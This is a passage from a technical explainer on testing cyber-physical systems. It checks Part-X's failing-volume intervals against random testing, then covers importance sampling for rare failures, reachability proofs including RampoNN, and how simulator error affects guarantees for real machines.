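At 2,300 feet, the interval is narrow and agrees with random sampling, which gave 0.000679. Near the altitude where crashes stop, Part-X found crashes more often than random sampling did, with far fewer runs. But the last two intervals are almost the same, although one aircraft can crash and the other probably cannot. At 2,338.5 feet, the lowest run cleared the ground by 0.06 feet. Pedrielli and colleagues call an interval that includes zero inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether the volume is tolerable.

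They also interpret the failing volume as the probability that a failing input exists, but these are different quantities. The four-step system certainly has failing inputs, so the probability that one exists is 1, while its failing fraction is 0.000084.

Part-X comes with mathematical bounds on its errors. For a region with n tests, the basic bound says that, with probability at least 1 − α, the label is wrong for a share of inputs no larger than

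(ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

where P is a probability from the local model. With P = 0.5 and α = 0.05, 20 tests give a bound of 53%, which is nearly worthless. With 2,000 tests in a single region the bound is 1%, while 2,000 random passes would give 0.15%. The theory also assumes that the Gaussian process settings are known, although in practice the tool has to estimate them from the tests.

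### Checking Part-X against random testing

Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 competition to report intervals for the fraction of inputs that fail. Khandait and colleagues publish these intervals but decline to analyse them in depth. Their random-testing results allow a rough check, calculated here from their tables. If random testing needs 74.1 runs on average to find a failure, about one input in 74 fails, or 1.3%. For CCx, the estimate also counts the runs from the four searches that found no failure. The table uses the results for step-shaped inputs.

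| Requirement | Failing fraction from random testing | Part-X interval |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | at most 0.02% | 0 to 0.056% |
| AT51 | 4.9% | 22% to 59% |
| AT52 | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| AT54 | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT6b | 0.21% | 3.4% to 20% |
| CC1 | 6.1% | 28% to 89% |
| CCx | 0.07% | 0 to 0 |

On AT1, the 15,000 random passes give a bound of 3/15,000, or 0.0002. This is consistent with Part-X's upper limit of 0.000558. The lower limit of zero is less informative than the search itself, because Part-X found a violation in all ten searches, after an average of 30.5 runs.

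Part-X's interval of 0 to 0 for the failing fraction of AT52, the requirement about second gear, is wrong. Ten of 741 random runs broke AT52, which puts the fraction between roughly 0.6% and 2.3%. Part-X itself broke AT52 in all ten searches, and did the same with CCx, whose interval is also 0 to 0. An engineer who read only the intervals would conclude that both requirements were safe. The interval for CC4 is 0 to 0 as well. Part-X never broke CC4, but CRLFal broke it in eight of ten searches.

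On several other requirements, the intervals are too high. If at least 28% of inputs broke CC1, random testing would need at most 3.6 runs on average to find a failure, but Part-X needed 17.6. If 3.4% of inputs broke AT6b, random testing would need about 29 runs, but Part-X needed 308.

The number of dimensions may explain much of this. Each input has three numbers for the F-16, about 14 for the transmission and 40 for the line of cars. With at most 2,000 runs, most of a 14- or 40-dimensional space is far from any tested input. Part-X counts too many inputs as possible failures where its local model is uncertain, and none where the model understates its uncertainty, perhaps because the margin is flat. Pedrielli and colleagues leave higher dimensions to future work. Until that work is done, a tester should compare the interval with the results of random tests, which need no model of the margin.

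### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

Rare-event estimation methods directly estimate the probability of failure in use. Corso and colleagues define this as the average, over the probability model of the inputs, of a quantity that is 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise. Plain random sampling can estimate it, but slowly. A typical error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes 1.2 million runs on the four-step system.

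Importance sampling cuts this to about 2,400 runs if the tester knows where to look. All the violations lie in the box with a volume of 0.002025. If the tester draws inputs only from this box, about one in 24 fails, so 2,400 runs produce about 100 failures. The weight p/q for each failure is 0.002025, because the test distribution makes inputs in the box more likely by the inverse of that factor. The estimate is therefore

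0.002025 × 100/2,400 ≈ 0.000084

The estimate is correct on average only if the tests can reach every failing input. Suppose the tester starts the range of u(0) at 0.8 instead of 0.4. This excludes about 20% of the violating inputs, so the estimate is about 20% too low on average. The results would not reveal the error, because no test reaches the excluded inputs. A method that learns the sampling distribution from past failures can produce the same error if it has found only one of several failing regions.

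When the sampling distribution covers every failure, the method gives an estimate with no systematic error and a measurable spread. An ordinary falsification search gives no such estimate. But the estimate holds only for the assumed input probabilities. If real operators choose the failing inputs ten times as often as assumed, the true failure rate is ten times as high.

### Proving part of the space safe

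Reachability analysis can prove safety when engineers apply it to the system itself rather than to a surrogate, as FReaK does. If the reachable set stays within the limit, no allowed input can push the output past it. According to *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025), these methods usually need the system's differential equations, so they do not apply to most large simulators.

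Even with the equations, the computed set is usually larger than the true one, because tracking exact shapes takes too much computation. For example, the four-step system with its inputs capped at 0.95 has a true maximum of 0.890625. If the analysis rounds the upper bound up by 0.01 at each step, the extra amounts add up to 0.01875 and the computed maximum is about 0.909. This is over the safety limit, so the analysis cannot prove that the system is safe, even though it is. Loose bounds can cause this kind of failure, but they never lead to an unsafe system being judged safe.

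If we know how strongly the inputs can affect the output, a single test can prove that many inputs are safe. In the four-step system, changing every input by at most r changes the output by at most 0.9375r. A constant input of 0.5 has a margin of 0.43125, so every input within 0.46 of it must also pass, which proves that 72% of the input space is safe. The fraction of the space that one run can cover shrinks quickly as inputs contain more numbers. A run that proves safety over a tenth of each number's range covers a tenth of the space if the input is one number, but only a ten-billionth if it is ten numbers.

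*Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* describes a related approach for black-box simulators. It uses discrepancy functions, which bound how far nearby runs can diverge. Testers estimate the function from sampled runs, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

Reachability can also narrow a falsification search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) analyses a controller's program together with a neural network that models the physical system. In one test case, the control program for a water tank has four branches, so running it for ten rounds allows 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of branches. RampoNN groups the sequences and computes bounds on the margin for each group. It discards groups with a positive lower bound as safe. Groups with a negative upper bound are unsafe. S-TaLiRo then searches the remaining, uncertain sequences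 for a violation.

The approach works only if the bounds are tight. For the tank, Tsujio and colleagues compared the computed range of states with the range seen in about ten million random samples. The computed range was between 4 and 220 times as large with ordinary networks, and between 1.9 and 2.7 times as large with a special type of network whose bounds are easier to compute. With the ordinary networks, almost every sequence remained uncertain, and the search ran out of time after three hours. With the special networks, RampoNN sped up the discovery of faults by up to 98%. If the final search finds no fault, that still proves nothing about the uncertain sequences, but the discarded ones need no further tests of the model.

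### From the simulator to the machine

A proof or an estimate from a model applies to the real machine only if the model behaves like the machine. In the parking test that McMinn described, the simulator's errors caused false collisions, which the engineers could investigate. A simulator error that masks a real fault is more dangerous, because engineers see no failure to investigate.

The capped four-step system passes every possible test, but its smallest margin is only 0.009375. If the real output is 1.1% higher than the model predicts, a constant input of 0.95 breaks the limit. Small errors at each step also add up. An error of at most e per step can shift the fourth output by

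e × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 1.875e

so the proof carries over to the real machine if e is at most 0.005. The four-step system is forgiving because it halves earlier errors at every step. In a long, unstable run they grow instead, as gradients do, so the simulation may be a poor guide to the machine.

A tester who knows the largest possible error can tighten the limit by that amount. If the simulated speed of a car may be wrong by up to 1, the search should treat any run above 119 as a possible violation of a limit of 120. The near miss at 119.6 would then need a test on a real car.

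That largest error is hard to find. Tsujio and colleagues assume that the engineer can supply a bound on the difference between their network and the real system. In practice, engineers have to run the machine and the simulator on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Some of these inputs should come close to the limit, where Chen and colleagues suspected that their water-plant predictor was less accurate. Physical runs are slow and expensive, so there may be only a few dozen. If 30 random comparisons all show an error below 1, the error could still be 1 or more on up to 10% of inputs, according to the 3/N bound.
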